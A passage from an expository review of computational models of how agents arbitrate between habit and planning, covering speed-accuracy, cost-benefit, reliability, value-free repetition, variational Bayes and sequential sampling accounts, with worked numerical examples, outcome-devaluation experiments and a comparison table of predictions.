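| Two actions, outcomes of clearly different value | Habit | Planning | Habit |

When the three researchers published the model, experiments had tested only one action, or two actions with different outcomes of equal value. All three theories correctly predict the results in both cases, so the experiments could not distinguish between them. A proper test has to offer both actions at once, because an animal that learns them in separate sessions never has to compare their values.

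### An estimate that devaluation does not change

The estimated benefit of planning depends only on stored values, which outcome devaluation doesn't change. In the A/B example, suppose the outcome of A becomes worthless and the agent's internal model includes this fact. If the agent planned, it would see that A is worth 0 and take B, which is worth 8 on average, but without planning it takes A and gets nothing.

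| | Agent's stored estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 |
| Action B, on average | 8 | 8 |
| Benefit of planning | 1 | 8 |
| Benefit minus the cost of 1.2 | −0.2 | 6.8 |

The agent takes A. It has applied the rule correctly, but it doesn't use what it knows to choose better because the estimated benefit of planning is 1 point. If the outcome of A had become poisonous and were now worth −100, planning would be worth 108 points, but the estimate would still be 1. Under this theory, a very important change is no more likely to make an agent plan than a trivial one, unless the agent experiences some of the consequences.

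The agent's estimate of what its time is worth can also be out of date. The average reward R̄ includes the reward the agent used to get from A, so if A was its main source of reward, its time is now worth less than R̄ implies. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with hunger. A hungry animal loses more by waiting than a full one, but in the model a change in hunger doesn't immediately change R̄.

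Even when planning resumes, the agent may evaluate the wrong action first. If rewards stop and the time needed to plan becomes worth less than 1 point, the agent in the example will evaluate B, because only B has an uncertain stored value. Three times out of four it will find that B is worth 6, which is less than the stored 10 for A, so it will take A again unless enough unrewarded choices have already lowered A's stored value.

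An out-of-date estimate of the benefit of thinking could explain behavior that the value of time alone cannot. In the coin games of Gillan and colleagues, thinking could save a player a cent per choice. If thinking takes a full second and the player values their time at 18 dollars an hour, that second costs half a cent, so thinking is worthwhile even for a single choice. A player who keeps paying the cent must therefore be underestimating the benefit of thinking, unless thinking has some drawback besides the time it takes.

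Keramati and colleagues concede that people sometimes seem to override a habit as soon as they hear or read about a change, and that their model cannot explain this. Telling someone that an outcome has lost its value updates the information they would use to plan but leaves the stored values alone, so the VPI stays the same. The model therefore predicts that a person who has already stopped planning will ignore the news at first. The coin-game players who stopped paying when they learned that the container was full may still have been planning, so they are not clear counterexamples. A better counterexample would be someone who has demonstrably stopped planning but changes course as soon as they are told.

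Keramati and colleagues also proposed a test with rats. A rat first gets moderate training in a T-shaped maze, where it learns to find food in the arm on its right, near a window. The experimenters then place it directly in that arm a few times, with the food missing or arriving at random, which makes its planner less certain but gives it no experience of choosing at the fork. The rat then starts from the opposite end of the maze, so that running towards the window requires a left turn. The model predicts that the rat will still run towards the window, because the planner's uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to plan. If the rat turns right out of habit, the model is wrong. The theory of Daw and colleagues allows this result, because it compares the planner's uncertainty with that of the habit system.

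The rule for deciding when to plan uses only stored values, because consulting the planner would take the time that the rule is supposed to save. An agent that always checks its internal model for changes will notice them, but it has to plan at every choice. Deciding from stored values alone saves that time, but the agent can then fail to act on a change that its internal model already includes.

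### The assumption of perfect planning

The rule assumes that planning reveals the exact value of an action. This is false early in learning, when neither system knows anything yet. The VPI is high, so the agent spends time planning with an empty model. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller built on the rule in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* (2013). They call the term "perfect information" somewhat incorrect for this reason, but add that a planner soon gives sensible estimates because it needs fewer observations. Keramati and colleagues reply that animals can often see the layout of a new place, and people can be told about it, before they have any experience of reward there. But even their simulated planner was imperfect, since it looked at most three steps ahead and used the stored habitual values for everything beyond that.

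People seem to do something similar. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, gave 30 people a three-step task. Participants mixed full planning with a shortcut in which they looked one step ahead and then relied on stored values. Those given 700 milliseconds per response used the shortcut more than those given two seconds. This supports the idea that people trade accuracy for speed, but contradicts the idea that they must choose either habit or perfect planning.

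In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) call the assumptions of the 2011 model "very strong". Their agent decides whether to plan each further step, rather than deciding once whether to plan. It estimates a path's value by adding up the rewards it has foreseen and using a stored value for whatever lies beyond. It looks another step ahead only if the expected improvement is worth the time. With the settings in their simulations, one more step removes only about 10 percent of the variance in a path's estimated value, whereas the 2011 rule assumed that planning removes all of it. As stored values become more reliable, the agent looks less far ahead, so habit takes over gradually.

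This makes planning more realistic but only partly solves the problem of out-of-date estimates. Once the agent has looked far enough ahead to foresee the devalued outcome, the new value enters its calculation and can prompt further planning. But the agent has only stored values when it decides whether to start planning, so a well-trained agent may never start. Dropping the assumption of perfect planning could even make this problem worse, because the assumption exaggerates what an agent can learn by thinking about an action. A more accurate estimate would be lower, so the agent would plan less often.

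The other main assumption, that planning is slower than habit, has better support. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practiced four responses for 4,000 trials and another for about 40. The experimenters then swapped two of the responses. The well-practiced group made more of the old responses than the other group when they had to answer quickly, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds. Participants learned a new rule and no reward lost its value, so the experiment supports the assumption that planning is slower but does not test how people decide whether to plan.

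### Combining stored values with simulated ones

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, developed a similar model with a simpler formula for the benefit of planning:

Value of information = C / (|Q₁ − Q₂| + ε)

C is the uncertainty about the action, Q₁ and Q₂ are the stored values of the two actions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the agent simulates what would follow the action, running more simulations when it is less certain. The threshold represents the effort and delay of planning, but unlike R̄ × τ, it doesn't change when rewards become more or less frequent.

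The two models also use the results of planning differently. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, the planned value replaces the stored one. Pezzulo and colleagues combine them:

New value = (stored value + C × sum of simulated values) / (1 + C × number of simulations)

Suppose the stored value is 10, C is 1, and three simulations show that the outcome is now worthless. The new value is 10 / 4 = 2.5, so the action still seems worth something to the agent because of the old value, even after three simulations of its true consequences.

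Pezzulo and colleagues tested the model in a simulated maze with two successive forks. When one path was clearly best, the agent stopped simulating after some practice, but later if the rewards were more variable. When the rewards were variable and the best two routes were worth 5 and 3, it kept simulating to the end. In another version, the researchers moved the reward after 50 trials, and the agent began simulating again once it found the old location empty. As in the model of Keramati and colleagues, the agent had to experience the change first. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that an overtrained agent may therefore be slow to react to devaluation.

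They also suggest that stored values could change without new experience. An agent could run simulations while resting or asleep and use the results to correct its stored values, so that it would choose well at the next opportunity without planning. If rats do this, the three days of devaluation in Turner and Balleine's experiment were not enough time for them to unlearn the habit.

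## Planning as effort that has to pay: cost-benefit arbitration and the expected value of control

In the speed-accuracy theory, the only drawback of planning is that it takes time the agent could have used to earn reward. Other researchers add that planning takes mental effort, which people dislike even when they are in no hurry. In their view, people weigh this effort against the extra reward that planning earns in the task. Someone with plenty of time to plan may therefore still act on a stored value because they don't expect planning to be worth the effort.

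### Planning as a use of cognitive control

Cognitive control refers to the processes that let a person pursue a goal despite distractions or strong habits. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which someone sees the word "green" printed in red and has to name the color of the print. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the color instead takes control.

Kool and colleagues collect evidence that planning draws on the same capacity. In one experiment, people had to remember two numbers during some trials of the original two-step task, and on those trials their choices showed almost no sign of planning. In another, people relied more on model-free values when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region critical for control. People who do better on Stroop-like tasks also tend to plan more.

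These results show that people plan less when they have less capacity for control, but a person whose memory is full of numbers may be unable to plan, whatever the reward. The cost-benefit view also needs evidence that people who could plan sometimes prefer not to. Kool and colleagues point to experiments in which people choose freely between tasks that need more or less control. Most prefer the less demanding task but accept the harder one if it pays enough.

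### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, expressed this trade-off as a formula. They describe control as a signal with an identity, such as "name the color", and an intensity. The expected value of control, or EVC, is what the agent can expect from sending a particular signal in its current state:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

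The sum runs over all possible outcomes, such as a correct response or an error. Pr is the probability of each outcome given the signal, and the cost rises with the signal's intensity. The value of an outcome includes what the agent can earn afterwards:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × max EVC(next signal, outcome)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent compares the available signals and sends the one with the highest EVC.

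Suppose a person does a single trial of the Stroop task, earning points for a correct answer and nothing for an error. The chances and costs below are invented for illustration.

| Control | Chance of a correct answer | Cost | EVC for a 3-point reward | EVC for 6 points | EVC for 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Weak | 70% | 2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 12 |
| Strong | 90% | 5 | −2.3 | 0.4 | 13 |

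The best choice is no control for 3 points, weak control for 6 and strong control for 20. The person's ability is the same in all three cases.

The reward matters only to the extent that control improves the chance of getting it. If a lottery decided the 20-point prize on half of the trials, strong control would earn only 2 points more than weak control, instead of 4. The extra effort is equivalent to losing 3 points, so weak control would now be best. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this by varying the reward and the efficacy of control, meaning how far the reward depends on performance. People exerted more control when either was higher.

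Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018) connect the EVC to the value of computation in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*. They treat each control signal as a choice of computation and suggest that a single signal can start an entire planning strategy. The value of computation for that strategy is then the EVC of planning minus the EVC of exerting no control. However, control is broader than planning, since naming the color a word is printed in takes control but no internal model of consequences.

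### The role of the anterior cingulate

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, makes this comparison. In their account, the dACC monitors information about the current state and the likely outcomes, then specifies which signal to send and how strong it should be, and the lateral prefrontal cortex implements that signal.

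Some of the most direct evidence comes from patients who were about to have surgery on the dACC. Sheth and colleagues recorded single neurons there during a Stroop-like task and found that the neurons fired more when the stimulus suggested conflicting responses. Before surgery, the patients responded faster to a conflicting stimulus if the previous one had also been conflicting, as if they had already increased control. After surgery, this adjustment disappeared.

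Brain scans and neuron recordings give opposite results for the second of two conflicting trials. Compared with a conflicting trial that follows an easy one, scans show less dACC activity, but recordings show more neuron firing. Shenhav and colleagues interpret the scans as reflecting monitoring, because the need for control is greatest after an easy trial, and the recordings as reflecting specification, because control is stronger after a hard one. But a theory that assigns both functions to the dACC can fit either pattern, so these results hardly test it.

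Researchers still disagree about the role of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC). *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes an earlier argument that dACC activity fits models of learning better than models of control. The theory of planning does not depend on the answer because, as Eder and Dignath (2019) point out in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, another part of the brain could perform the same calculation.

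### A learned value for each strategy

Kool, Cushman and Gershman apply the cost-benefit idea to the choice between planning and model-free control. They propose that people track the average reward each system earns in a given task, subtract a cost from the planning system's average, and use the system with the higher resulting value, which they call its controller value. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this kind of value "meta-level" because the agent uses it to choose between ways of deciding rather than between the options themselves.

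Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn controller values by model-free learning, but leave the exact rule open. In the simplest version, the agent stores a reward R for each strategy and corrects it by prediction error, as it does for actions. It then plans if

k × (R(planning) − R(habit)) > cost of planning

where k is the size of the current stakes relative to normal. In the A/B example, an agent with enough experience of both strategies will have stored 10 for habit and 11 for planning. The advantage of 1 point is less than the cost of 1.2, so the agent doesn't plan.

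This version stores the reward and the cost separately so that higher stakes can multiply the reward without multiplying the cost. If the agent stored only the net values, 9.8 for planning and 10 for habit, multiplying both by five would give 49 and 50, and it still wouldn't plan. It would have to learn separate net values for high stakes.

Learning which strategy earns more can also be slow. When both strategies would choose the same spaceship, the payoff doesn't show which is better. Even if a player could use each strategy separately for 100 trials and won a prize on about half of them, the estimated difference in winning rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. People may therefore start with a guess based on other tasks.

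Lieder and colleagues' Learned Value of Control model allows for this kind of guess. It predicts the value of a control signal from features of the situation:

Learned value = Σ (weight × feature) − cost

The agent adjusts the weights after each experience and applies them to any new situation with the same features. It usually chooses the signal with the highest predicted value but sometimes tries others. In simulations of five experiments on attention and control, the model explained people's learning better than two simpler models, one of which repeated a choice if it had worked and switched if it had not.

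Learned estimates of the value of control can be too high or too low. In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) let people choose on each trial whether to name the color or read the word, and rewarded only one of the two. Participants learned that certain colors and certain words each meant that naming the color would be rewarded. When a stimulus combined such a color with such a word, reading was rewarded instead, but people often still named the color, which is harder, and earned nothing. Simple laziness would have led them to read when they should have named the color. The more experience they had with the separate features, the more often they chose the harder task by mistake.

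This study's version of the model also penalizes changes in the level of control from one moment to the next. An agent would therefore need a larger expected benefit to start planning after acting without control than to continue planning.

### How this differs from the speed-accuracy theory

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray's agent recalculates the benefit of planning at each choice, from the stored values of the actions and its uncertainty about them. Kool, Cushman and Gershman's agent instead uses the average reward that planning has brought in the task so far, so it will give a low value to a planner that often makes mistakes. Keramati and colleagues' speed-accuracy rule ignores such mistakes, because it assumes that planning reveals the exact value of an action. But an agent can't tell from one average for a whole task which choices deserve thought. It needs something like Lieder and colleagues'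 features for that.

Kool and colleagues object that calculating the value of information at each choice leads back to the regress of deciding whether to decide. This objection is weaker against the speed-accuracy rule because that rule uses means and widths already in memory. The same problem arises if the agent calculates the EVC for every possible signal, which is one reason Lieder and colleagues proposed that the agent learn it instead.

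Even with stored values, the agent still needs a way to estimate the cost of planning. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman describe two extremes. The agent could simulate the planning process to see how hard it would be, but this takes much of the effort it is trying to save. Or it could use a cost stored from past experience, which may be wrong for the present problem. They also mention evidence that people judge effort from cues, using their intuitions about what makes a task hard.

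### Three predictions

The cost-benefit theory makes three predictions about people who know a task well. The table applies them to the A/B example.

| Situation | Extra reward from planning | Cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stakes | 1 | 1.2 | Habit |
| Five times the stakes | 5 | 1.2 | Planning |
| Five times the stakes, but planning earns no more than habit | 0 | 1.2 | Habit |
| Five times the stakes and five times the planning effort | 5 | 6 | Habit |

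**People should plan more when the stakes are higher**, if higher stakes multiply the rewards without changing the cost of planning. Theories in which the choice between the two systems depends only on their accuracy or reliability don't predict this, because a larger prize makes neither system more accurate. Kool and colleagues say that the speed-accuracy theory cannot immediately explain such an effect either. But an agent that multiplied its stored action values and their uncertainty by the announced stakes would plan more, because the value of perfect information would rise by the same factor.

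**Higher stakes should make no difference where planning earns no more than habit.** This prediction is more distinctive, because an agent that simply thought harder when there was more to win would plan more in any task. So would an agent that was uncertain about its actions and used the modified speed-accuracy rule, which still assumes that planning gives perfect answers. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested the first two predictions together by changing the stakes in both the redesigned two-step task and the original, where planning has no advantage.

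Taken literally, the theory also predicts that people will not plan in the original task, yet they typically plan to some extent. The theory can accommodate this if people choose between strategies with some randomness or still overestimate how much reward planning brings. But in the second case, higher stakes should increase planning after all.

**People should plan less when plans are longer, even if the rewards are the same.** Tracing more steps takes more effort, but it also takes more time, so the speed-accuracy theory makes the same prediction. People might also plan less because they lose track of the steps, or because a longer sequence delays the reward. A test of the effort theory has to show that people who can make the longer plan still choose not to.

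### Devaluation as a decision not to exert control

Eder and Dignath argue that people who keep responding for a devalued outcome may be able to override the habit, but don't because the benefit of control is too small to justify the effort. If people do weigh effort against reward in this way, a large enough incentive should make the same person respond to the changed goal without any new training.

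Eder and Dignath base their argument on experiments in which a cue for a reward makes people work harder for it. In one of their own experiments, participants learned which symbols went with red and yellow lemonade and, separately, which keys earned each drink. When a symbol appeared, they pressed the key for the matching lemonade more often. The researchers then made one lemonade taste bad. Its symbol no longer increased pressing for it among participants who had to drink what they earned right after each test block. Among participants who took their drinks away in bottles instead, the effect disappeared in the first block but returned in the second.

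Milder devaluations often leave the effect of the cue intact. Smokers who had just had a cigarette worked less for cigarettes overall, but a cigarette cue increased their efforts as much as before. Eder and Dignath argue that overriding the cue takes effort, which is worthwhile to avoid a disgusting drink but not to avoid a cigarette that is only temporarily less appealing. However, the symbols and the keys had never appeared together in training, so these experiments do not show that people override a learned link from a situation to a response. Eder and Dignath acknowledge that they devised their explanation after seeing the results, but it makes a new prediction that making control more effortful will bring back the effect of the cue even after a strong devaluation.

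Whether an incentive works should depend on how people estimate the benefit of control. If they calculate it from the current values of the outcomes, as in Eder and Dignath's account, a serious devaluation can prompt control by itself, and raising the stakes will help when the devaluation is milder. If they rely on controller values, a devaluation away from the task leaves their estimate unchanged, as in the speed-accuracy theory. In the A/B example, the stored advantage of planning is still 1 point after A becomes worthless. An announcement that all payoffs are five times larger would raise the stored advantage to 5, so the agent would plan and discover that A is worthless.

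But if B had always been worth 8 during training, planning would never have found anything better than A. The stored advantage of planning would then be zero, and multiplying it by five would leave it at zero. By the theory's second prediction, higher stakes would not make this agent plan. Long training in a stable task, which is how researchers usually try to create habits, would produce this kind of agent.

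The coin games of Gillan and colleagues could provide a test. Experimenters could tell players who keep paying for worthless coins that each choice now costs a dollar instead of a cent. The announcement alone might make some players reconsider and stop, so experimenters would need to tell a comparison group about a trivial change, such as a cost of two cents. If the dollar group kept paying too, experimenters could ask them to say what each choice would earn before making it. Players who then stopped would have been able to plan all along, and their failure to plan when a dollar was at stake would suggest that they had underestimated the value of planning.

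## Theories of habit that need no price on thinking

Several theories explain habit without assuming that the agent weighs the benefit of thinking against its cost. In some, cached values control behavior because they seem more reliable than a plan. In others, the agent plans and reaches the right answer but repeats its old action because it has taken it so many times before. So a coin-game player who keeps paying when a dollar is at stake may not be misjudging the value of planning.

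### Letting the more certain system decide

In the theory of Daw and colleagues, the planner and the cache each estimate an action's value and the variance of that estimate. The agent uses the estimate with the lower variance. This variance measures uncertainty about the action's true value, not randomness in the rewards. If pressing a lever produces a reward half the time and the agent knows the odds exactly, the value of pressing it is certain.

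Early in training, the planner's value estimates are more certain than the cached ones, because caching takes more trials to learn the same values. But each step of the planner's search adds computational noise, which training can't remove, while looking up a cached value adds almost none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that search always adds 0.006 to the planner's variance. Early in training, ignorance adds another 0.015, for a total of 0.021. The cache's variance is 0.030, so the planner controls the choice. After long training, ignorance adds only 0.005 and the planner's total is 0.011, but the cache's variance has fallen to 0.008, so the cache controls the choice.

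Daw and colleagues simulated up to 100 rewarded trials. With one lever, devaluation reduced pressing early in training but not late. Entering the food magazine, the last step before the reward, stayed under the planner's control because evaluating it takes one less step of search. When two actions earned two different foods, the planner kept control of both, since the agent had less experience of each, which reduced the cache's reliability more than the planner's. Experiments with rats show the same pattern, though the evidence on the magazine is weak, because the effect in the main experiment reached significance only when the researchers pooled normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

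This rule ignores time and effort. If all payoffs become five times larger, both variances become 25 times larger and the same system wins. Computational noise partly fills the role that time and effort play in other theories, because without it the simulated planner would have kept control and lever pressing would never have become a habit. But noise limits planning by making plans less accurate, whereas time and effort can make even an accurate plan not worth computing. Daw and colleagues mention that an agent could also weigh time or calories against accuracy at each step of the search, which would turn their theory into a cost-benefit one.

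The cache's certainty can be out of date, just as an estimate of the value of planning can. Devaluation away from the lever changes neither the cached value nor its variance. The size of the disagreement between the cache and the planner also doesn't affect which one the agent uses. If the cached value of an action is 10 and the planner's estimate is −100 but slightly less certain, the agent acts on the cached value.

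Some rats have to taste a devalued food before they will work less for it. The usual explanation is that the planner needs the taste to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the planner more certain, so that it controls behavior in place of the cache. If so, the theory predicts that rats with a disabled cache will work less for the food without tasting it first.

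### Keeping score of surprises

Working out full variances takes a lot of computation, which could cancel out whatever computation habit saves. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule from Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) that needs less computation. The agent tracks each system's prediction errors. The model-free learner's errors are its usual reward prediction errors, while the planner's error is larger the less it expected the situation an action led to. If the planner gave a spaceship a 90 percent chance of reaching the red planet, its error is 0.1 when the ship arrives there and 0.9 when it doesn't.

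*Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies this rule to obsessive-compulsive disorder and calculates each system's uncertainty differently. The model-free learner's uncertainty depends on the absolute size of its recent reward errors, so a pleasant surprise counts as much as a disappointment of the same size. The planner's uncertainty is a Bayesian estimate based on its past errors in predicting situations. Control then shifts gradually towards the system whose predictions have been more reliable.

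Long training with a steady reward shrinks the reward errors, which makes the cache look reliable. But in a predictable task, the planner's errors shrink too. Kim and colleagues note that in a perfectly stable environment the model settles into a fixed mixture of the two systems. The model therefore explains why people plan less when they can't predict where their actions will lead, but it explains less well why long training alone should produce a habit.

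Kim and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of planning, as well as its reliability, affects how much people plan. They gave 24 people a two-stage task in which the value of three colored tokens changed on every trial. The second stage offered either two options or four, and actions led to their usual destination either 90 percent or 50 percent of the time. They expected people to plan less with four options. In the best of 117 versions of their model, people planned more with four options, except when the destinations were also unpredictable.

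This result is awkward for a theory that predicts less planning whenever planning is harder. A cost-benefit theorist can reply that a larger choice may also increase the benefit of planning, which the experiment did not hold fixed.

### Habits that store no value

In both versions of the reliability theory, a habit is a cached estimate of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig drop this assumption in *Habits without Values*, where repetition alone strengthens an action. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use the same learning rule, which for the action just taken amounts to

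H(a) ← H(a) + α × (1 − H(a))

H is the strength of the habit and α is a learning rate. The strengths of actions the agent doesn't take shrink towards zero. The rule looks like model-free learning with the reward r replaced by 1, so the agent learns which actions it usually takes, regardless of the rewards they bring.

If habit strength starts at zero, repeating one action n times raises it to 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 0.04, the strength is 0.80 after 40 repetitions and almost 1 after 240. With α at 0.001, a value that Miller and colleagues used, it is only 0.21 after 240, so their simulations needed thousands of trials. Without a measured value of α, the theory cannot predict how much training makes a habit.

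Miller and colleagues place both planning and model-free learning in a single goal-directed system, because both choose actions by their expected reward. The habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system chose, so a plan that a person carries out often enough becomes a habit. A weighted combination of the two systems determines each choice:

Score = g × value + (1 − g) × H

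Here g is the weight of the goal-directed system, which falls as habits grow stronger. Suppose g is 0.5, devaluation has reduced the value of pressing a lever to 0, and resting is worth 0.4. After long training, H might be 0.9 for pressing and 0.1 for resting. Pressing then scores 0.45 and resting 0.25, so the agent tends to press. If shorter training had left H at 0.3 for pressing, pressing would score 0.15 and the agent would tend to rest.

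In this example the goal-directed system already has the right values, so the agent doesn't need to find out that the food is bad. It presses because H contains no information about food, not because it decided that thinking wasn't worth the effort. No change in the food can therefore alter H, and the habit weakens only when the agent does something else.

Miller and colleagues show how slowly a habit can change. In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the odds swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better, but the habit system keeps favoring A and switches to B only after the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. If habits stored value, relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change them, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019).

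Some of the evidence for this view comes from the brain. Damage to separate regions can make rats more habitual or more goal-directed, yet in brain scans, model-free and model-based learning mostly involve the same regions, largely the ones that goal-directed behavior depends on. This overlap is odd if model-free learning is habit, although the scans may be too coarse to separate the two kinds of learning. The view also fits the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last action regardless of its result.

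*Hierarchical Action Control* raises an objection to the theory that habits form through repetition and don't depend on value. Rats learned two sequences of actions, each for a different food. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats performed its sequence less often, although the individual responses seemed insensitive to the change. If the sequences were habits, they still depended on the value of the food. A defender of the theory could answer that the rats chose a sequence by its outcome and carried out the steps by habit, but would then have to say in advance which units of behavior repetition strengthens.

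### Habit as a prior

Theories in which the planning and habit systems compete need a mechanism that sets how much weight each one gets. Two models from 2024 instead derive the influence of habit from the decision process itself.

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, start from the Bayesian distinction between a prior, which is a belief held before some piece of information arrives, and a posterior, the belief that takes it into account. The information in this case is the goal. A habit is what the agent intends to do given only what it sees. A goal-directed intention also takes into account what the agent wants to see in the future. The agent acts on an average of the two, weighted by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

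Combined intention = (habit × its precision + goal × its precision) / (sum of the precisions)

Let −1 stand for turning left and +1 for turning right. An agent that habitually turns left now has a goal on the right, and its goal-directed intention has a precision of 4. If the habit has a precision of 1, the combined intention is (−1 + 4) / 5 = 0.6 and the agent turns right. If long training has raised the habit's precision to 16, the combined intention is (−16 + 4) / 20 = −0.6 and the agent turns left, even though its goal-directed intention is the same.

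Han and colleagues tested the model on a simulated robot that used a camera to find its way out of a T-shaped maze. The left exit was worth 1,000 points and the right exit 500. They trained 50 agents for each length of training (40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 movement steps), with at most 60 steps per trial. They then made the left exit worthless and gave each agent an image of the right exit as its new goal. In the first two trials after the change, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training chose the right exit significantly more often than before. The increase was less marked in agents with 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Some agents headed left first and then turned back.

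When the planner in this model searches for a way to reach a goal, it penalizes intentions that differ from the habitual one. This narrows the search and helps the agent reach goals it has never trained for, as long as its habits already cover the necessary movements. But an old habit can also distort the plan itself. In a separate test of relearning, the goal-directed system also took longer to adjust after longer training.

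The model does save computation, because the agent stops refining its plan once the combined intention is precise enough. A well-trained agent reaches that point sooner, so it plans less. Han and colleagues set the required precision by hand, and it works rather like a price on thinking. Precision weighting would favor a strong habit even without this stopping rule, but with the rule, the agent's confidence in the habit may cut short the planning it needs after a change.

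### Habit as a head start

Zhang and colleagues model a choice as a race between actions. Support for each action builds up over time, and the first action to reach a threshold is chosen. Habit determines how much support each action starts with, and goals determine how fast that support grows.

Leaving out the random variation in the real model, suppose the threshold is 1. A habitual action starts at 0.6 and gains 0.01 per step, while a better alternative starts at 0 and gains 0.08. The alternative reaches the threshold first, at step 13. If the agent must answer at step 5, the habitual action is ahead by 0.65 to 0.40. If more training has raised the habitual action's start to 0.95, it reaches the threshold at step 5 even without a deadline.

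In their simulation of devaluation, 500 agents trained for 40 or 240 trials in which pressing a lever brought food 60 percent of the time. Devaluation then reduced the importance of food from 0.8 to 0. After 40 trials, the agents pressed much less than a control group for which food kept its importance, but after 240, pressing declined at almost the same rate in both groups. The groups behaved similarly once training exceeded about 170 trials. When the agents trained with two levers for two foods, each habit reached only about half strength because the actions competed, and the agents stayed sensitive to devaluation.

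The head start alone was not enough to produce this result. When an agent no longer wants food, something else must bring the lever press over the threshold. In the model, this comes from goals that neither action can satisfy, such as finding a mate in an empty cage. The agent sometimes considers these goals and is unsure whether pressing might serve them. The effect appeared only when the setting for this uncertainty was between about 0.05 and 0.15, so the explanation is more fragile than the simple picture of a race suggests.

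The model also predicts that decisions will slow down immediately after devaluation, even in overtrained agents that keep pressing, because food no longer adds to the support for pressing. Keramati and colleagues' speed-accuracy theory instead predicts a delay before overtrained animals slow down, and no slowing in moderately trained ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that a weighted mixture of habit and goals could produce much the same choices as their model, so reaction times are a better test than choices alone.

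Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, found evidence against the simplest kind of mixture, in which each system has a fixed weight. They reanalyzed choices and reaction times from four sets of two-step data, with 84 to 179 people in each. The more the two systems disagreed about values, the less influence planning had and the more cautiously people chose. Lei and Solway had expected planning to gain influence when the systems favored different actions. The cause remains unclear because disagreement was closely correlated with the difference between the values each system assigned to the two options. If the pattern also holds for well-practiced habits, planning would lose influence just when a change of goal makes it most useful.

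### Where the theories disagree

All of these theories can reproduce insensitivity to devaluation, so this finding alone can't be used to choose between them. The table compares their predictions with those of the two cost-based theories. Several entries follow from the theories' equations but are not predictions the researchers made themselves.

An agent that overcomes a habit when the stakes rise is not necessarily planning more. In the lever example, multiplying the value of resting by five would raise its score from 0.25 to 1.05, above the 0.45 for pressing, so the agent would overcome its habit without any extra planning. In the two-step task, however, higher stakes multiply planned and cached values alike, so the repetition theory does not predict a rise in the planning weight w.

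Asking coin-game players what each choice will earn could also distinguish a failure to plan from a failure to act on the plan. Under the cost-based theories, someone who has just worked out that a coin is worthless should stop paying for it. Under the repetition theory and the two combined models, they could answer correctly and still pay. The experimenter would have to control the timing, because in the race model even a short pause gives the goal more time to influence the choice.

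| Theory | Higher stakes | Higher average reward | More repetition | Time pressure | Instructed change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-accuracy | More planning if stored values and their uncertainty grow with the stakes | Less planning | More habit if one action is clearly best | More habit if there is no time to plan | No effect at first if habit is in control |
| Effort cost-benefit | More planning where planning earns more | No change if the benefit and effort of planning stay the same | More habit if planning stops earning extra | More habit if hurried plans earn less | Works if the agent uses current values, not past averages |
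| Reliability | No change if both systems' uncertainty scales equally | No change | More habit, but less so close to the reward or with two rewarded actions | More habit if haste makes plans less accurate | No effect while the cache seems more reliable |
| Value-free repetition | Goals outweigh habit more easily | No change | More habit, even without reward | No clear prediction | Goal changes at once, habit does not |
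| Variational Bayes | No immediate change | No change | More habit as the prior becomes more precise | More habit if the search for a plan ends early | Goal changes at once, but a precise habit can outweigh it |
| Sequential sampling | Goals outweigh habit more easily | No change | More habit, even without reward | More habit | Goal changes at once, but habit keeps its head start |

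## Do people plan more when planning pays?

Raising the stakes is the easiest of these tests to run, because the experimenter only has to multiply the points. But it needs a task in which planners earn more than other players, and in the original two-step task they don't. Kool and colleagues showed this in the simulations described earlier. Among 197 real players, the correlation between the planning weight w and average reward was also weak, at 0.10, and could easily be due to chance.

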